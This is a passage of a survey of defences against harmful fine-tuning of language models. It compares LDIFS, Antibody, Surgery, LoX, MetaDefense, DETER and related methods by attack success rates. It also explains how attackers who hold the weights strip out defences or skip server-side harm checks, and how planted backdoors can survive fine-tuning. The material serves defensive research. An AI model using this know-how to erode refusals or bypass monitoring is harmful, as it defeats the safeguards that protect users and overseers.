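These gradients almost vanished in a copy of the model that already complied with harmful requests, probably because it had little left to learn from such requests. Its later layers still responded to maths problems about as strongly as before. Ham and colleagues used this difference to build a defence in which the provider attaches a removable LoRA module that makes the model comply with harmful requests, freezes it, and trains a second module on the customer's data. The provider then removes the first module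 and merges in a third that strengthens refusals.

Harmful examples in the data create a problem beyond forgetting, because the loss directly rewards the model for complying with harmful requests. A regulariser therefore has to oppose the task loss on those examples as well as limit drift.

### Which reference model to use

RIFT ties a model to its pretrained version, which would be the wrong choice here. The problem is easiest to see with a penalty on weights. Suppose the pretrained weights are W₀ and safety training changes them by Δ, so the customer's fine-tuning starts from W₀ + Δ. The penalty (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² has the gradient λΔ at that point. With a learning rate of η, the penalty alone would move the weights in one step of gradient descent to

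W₀ + (1 − ηλ)Δ.

A regulariser that pulls the weights toward the pretrained model from before safety training starts to undo that training even if the customer's data is harmless. If the reference is the safety-trained model instead, the regulariser's gradient is zero at the start of fine-tuning and pulls the weights back only as they move away.

RIFT's own loss is looser, because it only requires that the new features can be matched with the old ones, but it has a similar gap. A pretrained model's features probably distinguish a request about theft from one about cooking, and a model can retain that distinction whether it refuses the request about theft or answers it. Using the pretrained model as the reference can therefore help to retain linguistic features, but not refusals learned later. The safety-trained model was developed from the pretrained one, so tying training to it instead should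 also retain much of the knowledge of language. However, the regulariser cannot add refusals that the safety-trained model never had.

Even with the right reference, a model can retain its features and still stop refusing harmful requests, because fine-tuning can change how the rest of the network turns those features into words. LDIFS, the feature penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues designed for CLIP, compares features only on the training examples. If the customer's data contains no harmful requests, the penalty does not directly cover the features that such requests produce. A provider could add its own harmful prompts to the comparison or constrain the model's outputs instead. ConstrainedSFT does the latter by limiting how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of each answer, where a refusal typically begins.

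It also makes sense to measure refusals and harmful content separately, because the defence that does best on one may not do best on the other. Akram and colleagues combined two pre-release defences on Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned the model on partly harmful data. The combination produced the least harmful text according to OpenAI's moderation score, but one of the defences alone kept the highest refusal rate, at 50%. They used ten prompts and one run per method, so that rate represents five refusals and the ranking could be due to chance.

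### LDIFS as a safety defence

In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested LDIFS with a safety-trained Llama-2-7B as the reference model. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. The table also includes two other defences. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on the provider's safety data, and limits how far the weights move each time. Once training is over, Antidote, their own method, zeroes the weights that matter most for harmful answers. Each entry gives the attack success rate, then accuracy on the customer's task.

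| Defence | Film-review sentences | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4%, 95.2% | 79.6%, 92.7% | 77.8%, 21.9% |
| LDIFS | 72.3%, 93.2% | 69.6%, 87.1% | 68.5%, 6.1% |
| Lisa | 68.2%, 93.2% | 74.8%, 90.8% | 73.2%, 21.9% |
| Antidote | 64.6%, 93.4% | 69.5%, 88.0% | 65.3%, 16.1% |

LDIFS reduced the attack success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The rates are high partly because the safety-trained model probably complied with about half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning. Attacks still succeeded 52.8% of the time when Huang and colleagues set the learning rate so low that the model learned almost no maths. On film reviews, the harmful data added roughly 27 points to that baseline, and LDIFS prevented about 7 of them.

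LDIFS did worse on maths, where it removed most of the accuracy the customer wanted and still left the attack success rate at 68.5%. Solving maths problems probably requires larger changes to a model's features than labelling reviews does, and the features that LDIFS held fixed seem to have mattered more for learning maths than for refusing harmful requests. The method also made fine-tuning take 1.5 times as long and use almost twice as much memory. Huang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so more careful tuning might improve these figures.

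Later papers mostly leave LDIFS out of their comparisons. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le et al., 2026) and *Surgery* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) cite it but do not test it. *SLDR* (2026), a more recent defence, is compared with Lisa, Antidote and four other methods, but not with LDIFS. Feature retention can therefore be compared with the newest defences only indirectly.

### Antibody

Antibody starts before any customer arrives. During safety training, the provider also minimises

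L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(θ′), over all θ′ within a distance ρ of θ,

where L_harm is the loss on examples that comply with harmful requests. This difference is the most that a small change in the weights could reduce that loss. When it is small, the model is in a flat region where harmful examples produce only small gradients. Another term trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update.

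During the customer's fine-tuning, Antibody weights each example by how the model itself rates the answer. For a request x with a supplied answer y, the score is

r = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ],

where the refusal is a stock sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request". A safety-trained model should find the refusal more likely than a harmful answer, which gives harmful examples low scores. The program divides the scores by a temperature and turns them into weights that add up to 1 across the batch. Suppose two ordinary examples have scores of 2 and 1 and a harmful one has −2. At a temperature of 1, the setting that Nguyen and colleagues use, their weights are 72%, 27% and 1%, instead of a third each. The harmful example has almost no influence, although the two ordinary ones now count unequally too.

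The scores come from the model in training, not from a frozen copy. If its refusals start to erode, harmful examples gain weight and can erode them further. The simulated-update term is meant to prevent this and seems to help. On maths problems with 20% harmful data, the flatness term reduced the attack success rate from 23.9% to 13.0%, adding the example weights reduced it to 4.4%, and the full method reduced it to 1.2%.

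### Surgery

Surgery acts on attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In many heads, one token, often the first, receives a disproportionate share of the attention. Researchers call it an attention sink. Liu and colleagues measure the average attention that the other tokens in a text give to the sink. For each head h, they take this average on harmful requests with compliant answers and subtract the average on harmful requests with refusals. If the difference is d_h, the training loss is

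task loss + λ · average over all heads of max(0, d_h).

The penalty discourages any attention head from giving the sink more attention when the model complies than when it refuses. The provider needs its own examples of compliance and refusal, but no reference model.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that the method works. When Liu and colleagues increased the harmful share from zero to a half in models trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580. They also tried switching heads off, but they write in one place that disabling the positive heads reduces harmful output and in another that it increases it. A similar penalty on the size of the heads' activations worked almost as well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an attack success rate of 9.4% compared with 8.9%. On Gemma-2-9B it was less safe (11.6% compared with 8.2%)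 but more accurate (81.0% compared with 77.1%). Much of the benefit may therefore come from penalising differences between harmful and safe answers, with no special role for attention sinks.

### Results for the newer defences

Both studies used 1,000 training examples for these results. Each entry again gives the attack success rate, then task accuracy.

| Study and model | Harmful share | Defence | Film-review sentences | Maths problems |
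|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 20% | None | 36.3%, 92.7% | 23.9%, 10.9% |
| | 20% | Lisa | 22.9%, 92.5% | 5.9%, 9.2% |
| | 20% | Antibody | 1.5%, 93.6% | 1.2%, 15.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10% | None | 34.2%, 94.5% | 27.6%, 64.7% |
| | 10% | Lisa | 18.7%, 95.0% | 14.8%, 69.5% |
| | 10% | ConstrainedSFT | 29.3%, 87.8% | 17.6%, 67.6% |
| | 10% | Surgery | 9.4%, 94.5% | 8.9%, 68.5% |

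Antibody also kept attack success low as the harmful share grew. With 25% harmful data in the maths training set, its attack success rate was 1.3%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. It did much worse when the customer's data consisted of general instructions, with a rate of 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for Lisa. Such data may look more like harmful requests and answers than maths problems do. Antibody's safety training, which the provider runs only once, took 5.8 hours instead of 1.0, and each customer's fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26. Surgery added only about three minutes to an eleven-minute run.

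These figures aren't comparable enough to rank Antibody, Surgery and LDIFS against one another. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B on film reviews with 20% harmful data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% in Nguyen and colleagues' study and 79.4% in Huang and colleagues'. The two studies used different safety training, learning rates, numbers of examples and test prompts. Results also differ between studies for SafeGrad, a method that removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SafeGrad, reports an average attack success rate of 4.0%, while Liu and colleagues measured an average of 16.3%.

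All three studies tested Lisa, which allows a rough comparison between LDIFS and the two newer defences. LDIFS and Lisa gave broadly similar protection in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Both newer defences did clearly better than Lisa on film reviews and maths, so they would probably have done better than LDIFS too.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a widely used set of harmful examples has overlaps between the parts for safety training, attack and testing, so they built separate sets. Surgery's experiments use the original set, which may make its results look better than they should. On two other sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, attacks succeeded 9.5% and 13.0% of the time with Surgery, compared with 28.8% and 30.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the protection carries over.

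### Mixing in safety examples

A provider can also protect refusals by adding to the customer's data. SafeInstr, a method from Bianchi and colleagues, mixes in examples of safe answers to harmful requests. It works much like replay, because the loss now covers behaviour that the model might otherwise forget. *LoX* includes it in a comparison on the safety-trained Llama-2-7B model described above:

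| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, SafeInstr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 2.5% | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly | 2.5% | 52% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 2.5% | 32% | 4% |
| Examples that change the model's identity | 1 example | 84.3% | 14% |
| Wholly harmful dataset | 3 examples | 63% | 57% |

A few safety examples almost eliminated the damage from ordinary data, but they did little against the wholly harmful dataset. That test used three safety examples to about a hundred harmful ones, so it provides little evidence about larger amounts. A provider could add hundreds, but it would not know in advance how many it needed.

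To find which safety examples help most, Pham and colleagues sorted a pool of 2,483 examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore selects such refusals and spreads them across categories of harm.

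Another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average was 2.37 with no safety data, 1.84 with 100 safety examples chosen at random, and 1.39 with 100 chosen by the best version of the method. Pham and colleagues describe the 100 examples in their abstract as 0.05% additional data, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000. The best version reduced the score by 41%, and selection accounts for a little under half of that reduction. The 41% may also include some luck, because the same version scored slightly worse, at 1.44, with 150 examples. A version that draws refusals evenly from each category averaged 1.59 over repeated runs with 100 examples and 1.19 with 150. With 1,000 examples, it scored 0.53 and random choice scored 0.57, so selection matters mainly when safety examples are scarce.

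These experiments may not directly test forgetting. Pham and colleagues name their main model as Llama 2 7B, Meta's name for the version without safety training. If they used that version, the added examples taught it to refuse for the first time. But they repeated the comparison on instruction-trained models. With 100 safety examples, Llama 3 Instruct scored 0.83 with random choice and 0.70 with behaviour-aware sampling, and Qwen2.5 Instruct scored 1.09 and 0.97.

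As Pham and colleagues added more safety examples, the models also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

### Setting the strength of the constraint

The provider has to choose how tightly to constrain training without knowing which examples are harmful. Liu and colleagues tested different values of λ, the weight on Surgery's penalty, when training on maths problems with 10% harmful data. Each entry gives the attack success rate, then task accuracy.

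| λ | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.6%, 64.7% | 27.3%, 90.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.0%, 67.4% | 24.5%, 90.2% |
| 10 | 10.7%, 68.1% | 17.5%, 90.4% |
| 100 | 9.0%, 68.5% | 12.8%, 90.5% |
| 300 | 8.9%, 68.5% | 11.3%, 90.8% |
| 500 | 8.4%, 68.4% | 22.2%, 86.7% |

A penalty strength of 0.1 was too weak to counter the task loss, and safety eroded almost as much as with no defence. On Llama, any value from 10 upwards worked reasonably well. On Qwen, raising it from 300 to 500 reduced accuracy by four points and doubled the attack success rate, so a setting that works for one model can be too strong for another.

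Other constraints can prevent the model from learning the customer's task. *Lisa* (2024) tested elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights. It had the second-lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, but its task accuracy was about 80 points below Lisa's. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Lisa also performed poorly on the customer's task when the customer supplied little data. With 1,000 examples, its accuracy on film reviews was 33.7%, compared with 94.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

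The learning rate and the number of epochs also affect how well a constraint works. Huang and colleagues varied the learning rate for LDIFS on maths problems and found no good setting. At 0.00001, attacks succeeded 59.0% of the time, but the model solved only 5.4% of the problems. At 0.001, accuracy rose to 14.1%, but attacks succeeded 78.5% of the time, about the same as with no defence. Surgery did work at a middle learning rate of 0.000005, where attacks succeeded 8.9% of the time and accuracy was 68.5%. At a tenth of that rate, attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but accuracy was 19.4%. At ten times the middle rate, attack success rose to 23.3% and accuracy fell to 6.2%. A service that lets customers choose these settings gives up some control over the defence.

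Task accuracy alone is a poor guide for tuning, because it can stay high while the model stops refusing harmful requests. A provider can instead tune on its own datasets that resemble customers' uploads, varying the task, the size and the proportion of harmful examples, including zero. For each model it offers, it can look for a regularisation strength that keeps the attack success rate low across these datasets without greatly reducing accuracy on the harmless ones. After each customer's training run, it can test the model on new harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and held-out examples of the customer's task before giving the customer access.

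## When the attacker runs the training

The defences in the previous section work because a provider runs the fine-tuning on its own computers. Many developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them with any data and any loss function. A defence that only changes the fine-tuning procedure gives no protection against such a person.

1. A fine-tuning-stage defence is part of a training procedure. It changes the loss, the data or the constraints of one training run, and has no effect on a run that leaves it out.
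2. Whoever holds the weights chooses the procedure.
3. An attacker who wants to remove a behaviour has no reason to include a step that preserves it.

The attacker's run will therefore lack the defence, and the model's only protection is whatever resistance its weights had when the attacker obtained them.

An attacker who controls training can remove RIFT's defence by setting the retention weight α to zero, which leaves the plain adversarial fine-tuning that Dong and colleagues used as their baseline. Nothing in the finished classifier forces a later run to include the retention term.

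In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They class RIFT and ROAST as fine-tuning-stage defences and call both unsuitable when an attacker controls the fine-tuning. They also rule out methods that repair a model after fine-tuning, since an attacker has no incentive to run the repair. The same reasoning applies to LDIFS, Surgery and SafeInstr. Antibody is a partial exception because its provider makes the model less sensitive to harmful examples before any customer arrives. That part of the defence would stay in published weights, but the reweighting of examples would not.

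This limits RIFT's scope but doesn't mean it fails at its own task. Dong and colleagues designed RIFT to defend against attackers who swap words in a finished classifier's input and have no access to α. Retraining a downloaded copy of a film-review classifier wouldn't help these attackers either, because the developer's copy would still label their reviews as before. With a chat model, the attacker wants the retrained copy itself, because it answers requests that the original refuses.

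### Resistance left in the weights by earlier training

A developer can also train with a regulariser before publishing the weights, and some of its effect may then survive in them. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, tested this with a method they call LfU. At each training step, the program attaches temporary LoRA matrices to the model and moves them one step in the direction that raises the training loss. It then compares the features at every layer with and without this disturbance. The loss is

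task loss + λ · average of ‖h − h′‖²,

where h is a feature vector of the undisturbed model and h′ is the corresponding vector of the disturbed one. LDIFS compares a model with a frozen copy of its earlier self, whereas LfU compares it with a slightly damaged version of its current self. If the training data consists of refusals, raising the loss makes refusals less likely, so LfU rehearses the kind of damage that harmful fine-tuning does.

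Nam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 refusals with LfU and with several other methods. They then fine-tuned each model on harmful answers for five steps, without any defence. The table gives the attack success rate before and after those five steps on three sets of harmful requests.

| Safety training | HEx-PHI | PureBad | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.7% → 34.8% | 3.0% → 55.0% | 0.2% → 7.3% |
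| Random noise on the embeddings | 2.4% → 29.1% | 3.0% → 37.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| Loss on requests as well as answers | 5.8% → 60.9% | 8.0% → 80.0% | 1.2% → 81.9% |
| LfU | 2.4% → 5.8% | 4.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 0.6% |

How a developer trains a model can therefore affect how well it withstands later training by someone else. The ordinary and LfU models looked almost the same before the attack, so a developer who tested them only then would have seen no reason to prefer LfU. But the attack lasted only five steps, and an attacker with the weights can continue for as long as they like. The result therefore shows only that LfU slows the loss of refusals at the start of an attack.

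There is less reason to expect such resistance from RIFT, because its training simulates altered inputs, while LfU simulates altered weights, which is much closer to what harmful fine-tuning does. LfU also slows training. When Nam and colleagues trained on maths problems, a step with LfU took about three times as long as an ordinary one, or 1.7 times as long in a version that shifts the features directly.

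### Attackers who want to avoid forgetting

The third premise is too simple because an attacker usually wants a capable model that complies, and careless fine-tuning can damage the model's other abilities. Such an attacker might keep a retention term to protect them.

A retention term would not protect refusals when the attacker runs the training, because it preserves only what its reference model and comparison data cover, and the attacker chooses both. As the previous section showed, a penalty that ties a model to its pretrained version can by itself undo safety training. An attacker who used a retention term would probably end up with a more useful model that was no safer.

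Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals while barely changing task performance, even without a retention term. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film-review sentences mixed with harmful examples. As the harmful share rose from zero to 20%, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 20.9%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed between 92% and 93%. Even with 90% harmful examples, accuracy was 90.4%.

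### Honest users and hosted models

Most people who fine-tune a published model are not attackers, but they can still weaken its refusals by accident. A developer could publish a training script that includes a retention term by default, and honest users would have little reason to remove it if it did not interfere with their work. LDIFS would be a poor default because it slowed training and removed most of the accuracy on maths problems. Surgery would be a better one, since it took little extra time and had little effect on accuracy.

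If a developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers and offers fine-tuning as a service, it controls the training procedure, so the argument above no longer applies. It can also repair the model after the customer's training. In *SLDR*'s main experiment, such a repair reduced the average attack success rate from 11.5% to 0.1%. But if someone steals the weights, or the developer later publishes them, anyone with a copy can train the model without these defences.

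### A poisoned reference model

Sometimes the attacker runs the pretraining and the defender runs the fine-tuning. A developer who uses RIFT normally downloads a pretrained model. Whoever trained or altered that model may have planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue in the input. Forgetting the backdoor would then be useful, but a retention term could preserve it.

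Ordinary fine-tuning weakens or removes some backdoors, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) attributes this to malicious features being overwritten. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) took a network trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. This erased one kind of backdoor slowly and another within a single epoch. A third kind, which depends on the network's design rather than its weights, survived.

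Backdoors in language models also vary in how well they survive fine-tuning. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning removes backdoors in a model's higher layers but not those in its first layers. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021), backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data, but they worked less well when the attacker had prepared them on single sentences and the developer then fine-tuned on full IMDB reviews.

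How much the weights change may explain some of these differences. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a study in which ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the magnitudes of the weights. The researchers suggested that training could not escape the solution that contained the backdoor. A stronger form of fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) removed backdoors within a few epochs. If larger changes remove backdoors, a penalty that keeps changes small, such as L2-SP, should help backdoors survive.

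RIFT's effect is harder to predict. Its retention term matches the trained model's features of a reworded review with the frozen model's features of the original. Neither version normally contains the trigger, so the term doesn't directly reward the model for keeping the backdoor. It could still preserve one by accident if the backdoor depends on weights that the retained features also need. The danger is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it because none of the experiments above used a retention term. A developer could test it by fine-tuning a deliberately poisoned model with and without the term and comparing how often the trigger still works.

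Inspecting the downloaded model beforehand may not be enough, since some recent attacks plant backdoors that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. RIFT learns projections to compare two sets of features, so the reference model does not have to be the one being fine-tuned. As another precaution, the developer could use a reference model from a more trusted source, although that would not remove a backdoor from the starting weights.

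### Strengthening safety training before release

LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, is a pre-release defence that needs no further training. It starts from two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. Let W₀ be a weight matrix before safety training and Δ the change that safety training makes to it. The developer releases

W = W₀ + Δ + c · P(Δ),

where P(Δ) is the most important part of the change and c is a positive number. LoX therefore exaggerates part of what safety training did.

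LoX finds P(Δ) using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, in order of size. Perin and colleagues hypothesised that the few largest parts account for most of a model's safety. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, then rebuilt it from W₀ and only the largest parts of Δ. Six parts per matrix, out of 4,096 in each attention matrix, were enough to restore its refusals, and P(Δ) is the sum of those six.

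They also hypothesised that fine-tuning weakens refusals by counteracting these largest parts. As evidence, they measured the share of the total change from W₀ that lies in the directions of the largest parts. For the ten largest, this share fell from 39% to 22% after fine-tuning on maths problems. But the share can fall even if the safety part stays intact, because fine-tuning also adds changes in other directions.

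In most of the experiments c is 1.25, so the change along the chosen directions becomes 2.25 times its original size. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 1 unit in one of these directions and harmful fine-tuning moves them back by 0.8. An ordinary model is left with 0.2 units of change, and a model with LoX is left with 1.45. This assumes that fine-tuning moves the weights back by the same amount in both cases, which it may not.

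The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning on five datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Ten examples that change the model's identity | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Wholly harmful dataset (100 examples) | 63% | 9% |

The reduction from 63% to 9% is the most relevant here, because the attacker's run contained no defence. SafeInstr, which needs whoever runs the training to cooperate, barely helped on that dataset. It did better than LoX on Alpaca, Dolly and the identity examples, so it may be the better choice for honest users.

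LoX also failed in several tests. When Perin and colleagues used about a third as much data for safety training, LoX raised the attack success rate on the identity examples from 69.3% to 81.3%. Results on those examples also varied a lot between runs. With the larger amount of safety data, three runs with LoX gave 12%, 38% and 77%, which average to the 42.3% in the table. Changing c and the number of parts gave averages from 7.3% to 97.6%, compared with 84.3% without LoX, and a developer can't know before an attack which settings will work against it.

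Higher learning rates and longer training also weakened the defence. At the highest learning rate that Perin and colleagues tried on maths problems, LoX did no better than the model without it after one and six epochs, and worse after two. They also trained on Dolly for up to six epochs at two learning rates, then compared the most helpful model that used LoX with the most helpful one that didn't. The attack success rate was 33% with LoX and 60% without. LoX still helped, but far less than in the shorter run, where the attack success rate was 7%.

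Extrapolation can also damage the model. Before any fine-tuning, LoX reduced Llama-2's average helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale. At c = 1.5, some answers became nonsense, and one version of Mistral-7B needed c as low as 0.5 to avoid this. On Mistral, LoX lowered the attack success rate after training on Alpaca by only three percentage points, from 69% to 66% in one version and from 80% to 77% in the other.

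A defence like LoX also assumes that attackers can't get the model as it was before safety training. Perin and colleagues acknowledge that someone with that version already has an unaligned model. If a developer publishes both versions, strengthening refusals in the safety-trained one gives little protection against a determined attacker.

### What happens when training continues

An attacker who controls the training also decides when it stops. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) tested several defences with much longer fine-tuning. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on news topics, with 10% harmful examples in a format that the safety training had not covered. The table gives the attack success rate after 20, 50 and 100 epochs.

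| Defence | When it acts | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Before release | 41.4% | 66.6% | 74.3% |
| RepNoise | Before release | 64.6% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Vaccine | Before release | 53.7% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Booster | Before release | 59.4% | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| BackdoorAlign | During fine-tuning | 53.5% | 64.9% | 73.0% |
| PTST | Fine-tuning and use | 63.5% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
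| MetaDefense | Before release and during use | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Jiang and Pan write that the other methods' attack success rates rise by 10% to 30% with longer training. In their table, the rise is 32.9 percentage points for ordinary safety training, between 11.8 and 19.5 for four of the defences, and 5.1 for RepNoise. RepNoise's rate rose less because it was already 64.6% at 20 epochs.

All five rival defences did worse than ordinary safety training at 20 epochs, so this experiment mostly shows how defences that had already failed got somewhat worse. Some of them work much better against plainly worded requests. On Llama-2-7B, Booster reduced the average attack success rate for such requests from 38.8% to 3.5%. A test that started with a defence working that well would show more clearly how quickly a working defence weakens. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) is about why defences against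 malicious fine-tuning erode under continued training.

MetaDefense stays near 2%, but its protection depends on who runs the finished model. Before release, the developer trains the model to classify requests and partly written answers as harmful or harmless. The server then has the model classify each request before answering it, and the partial answer at intervals during writing, and stops if the result is "harmful". The model could still make these classifications after 100 epochs of fine-tuning. But an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the checks, just as they can leave out a loss term. Jiang and Pan designed the method for hosted models, where the provider controls this step.

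Results from different studies are hard to combine because the studies use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) describes this as a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation. It introduces a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 models with published weights, some of which include defences. Such a comparison is more useful to a developer choosing a pre-release defence than the figures from each defence's own paper.

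### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Refusals are a weak protection if the model still has the knowledge an attacker wants, because fine-tuning only has to make it answer. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. The attacker then has to teach the model the missing material, and the developer can measure the defence by how much training that takes.

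In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They trained language models from scratch on educational web pages after removing the most medical 20% of the text. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step of gradient ascent, which raised the loss on some of the removed documents. These extra steps train the model not to predict medical text, while the ordinary steps keep teaching it everything else.

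They then played the attacker and fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research papers. They counted how many tokens it took to reach the same loss on new PubMed text as a model that had trained on the unfiltered data. For each model they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this loss fastest. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Model size | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | DETER |
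|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The attacker needed three times as many tokens against DETER as against document filtering alone in the smallest model, and this advantage grew with model size to about 20 times in the largest. General knowledge declined little, though biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, declined somewhat more.

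RMU is meant to remove knowledge after pretraining. It pushes the model's features for medical text towards a random vector while preserving its features for other text. In the 521-million-weight model, RMU looked slightly more effective than DETER before the attack because it raised the loss on medical questions more. But the attacker needed only about a tenth as much text to undo it as was needed against DETER. A model's poor performance on a subject is therefore not a reliable sign that the subject would be hard to teach it.

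Glarou and Jaggi saw the same thing when they varied DETER itself. The optimiser normally keeps separate running averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When the two shared these averages, the models became far worse at medical text, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing the averages also harmed performance on biology much more than keeping them separate did.

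The attack on DETER still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly two minutes on one A100, not counting the search for good settings. Every method lost its advantage on PubMed text within Glarou and Jaggi's attacks. However, the model trained with DETER still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions at the end of a longer attack.

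The results may not carry over to dangerous subjects or to much larger models. The largest model has about a billion weights and had a gentler suppression setting than the smaller ones, so the trend with size could partly reflect that setting. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, also act during pretraining but do not use gradient ascent. They reserve some of a model's neurons and attention heads for an unwanted subject and let texts labelled with that subject update only those parts. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. They tested this on a 254-million-parameter model, using Wikipedia's biology articles as the unwanted subject. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return the model to the level of an ordinarily trained one, compared with 13 million after RMU.

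Strict filtering, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, required the same 92 million tokens, and filtering biology alone required 85 million. Shilov and colleagues' method therefore resisted fine-tuning no better than strict filtering and only slightly better than filtering biology alone. Its main advantages were that it removed more biology for the same loss on other subjects and, in a separate experiment, worked better when many of the unwanted texts had no label. However, it needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge. The token counts in the two studies aren't comparable, because the models, texts and recovery targets differ.
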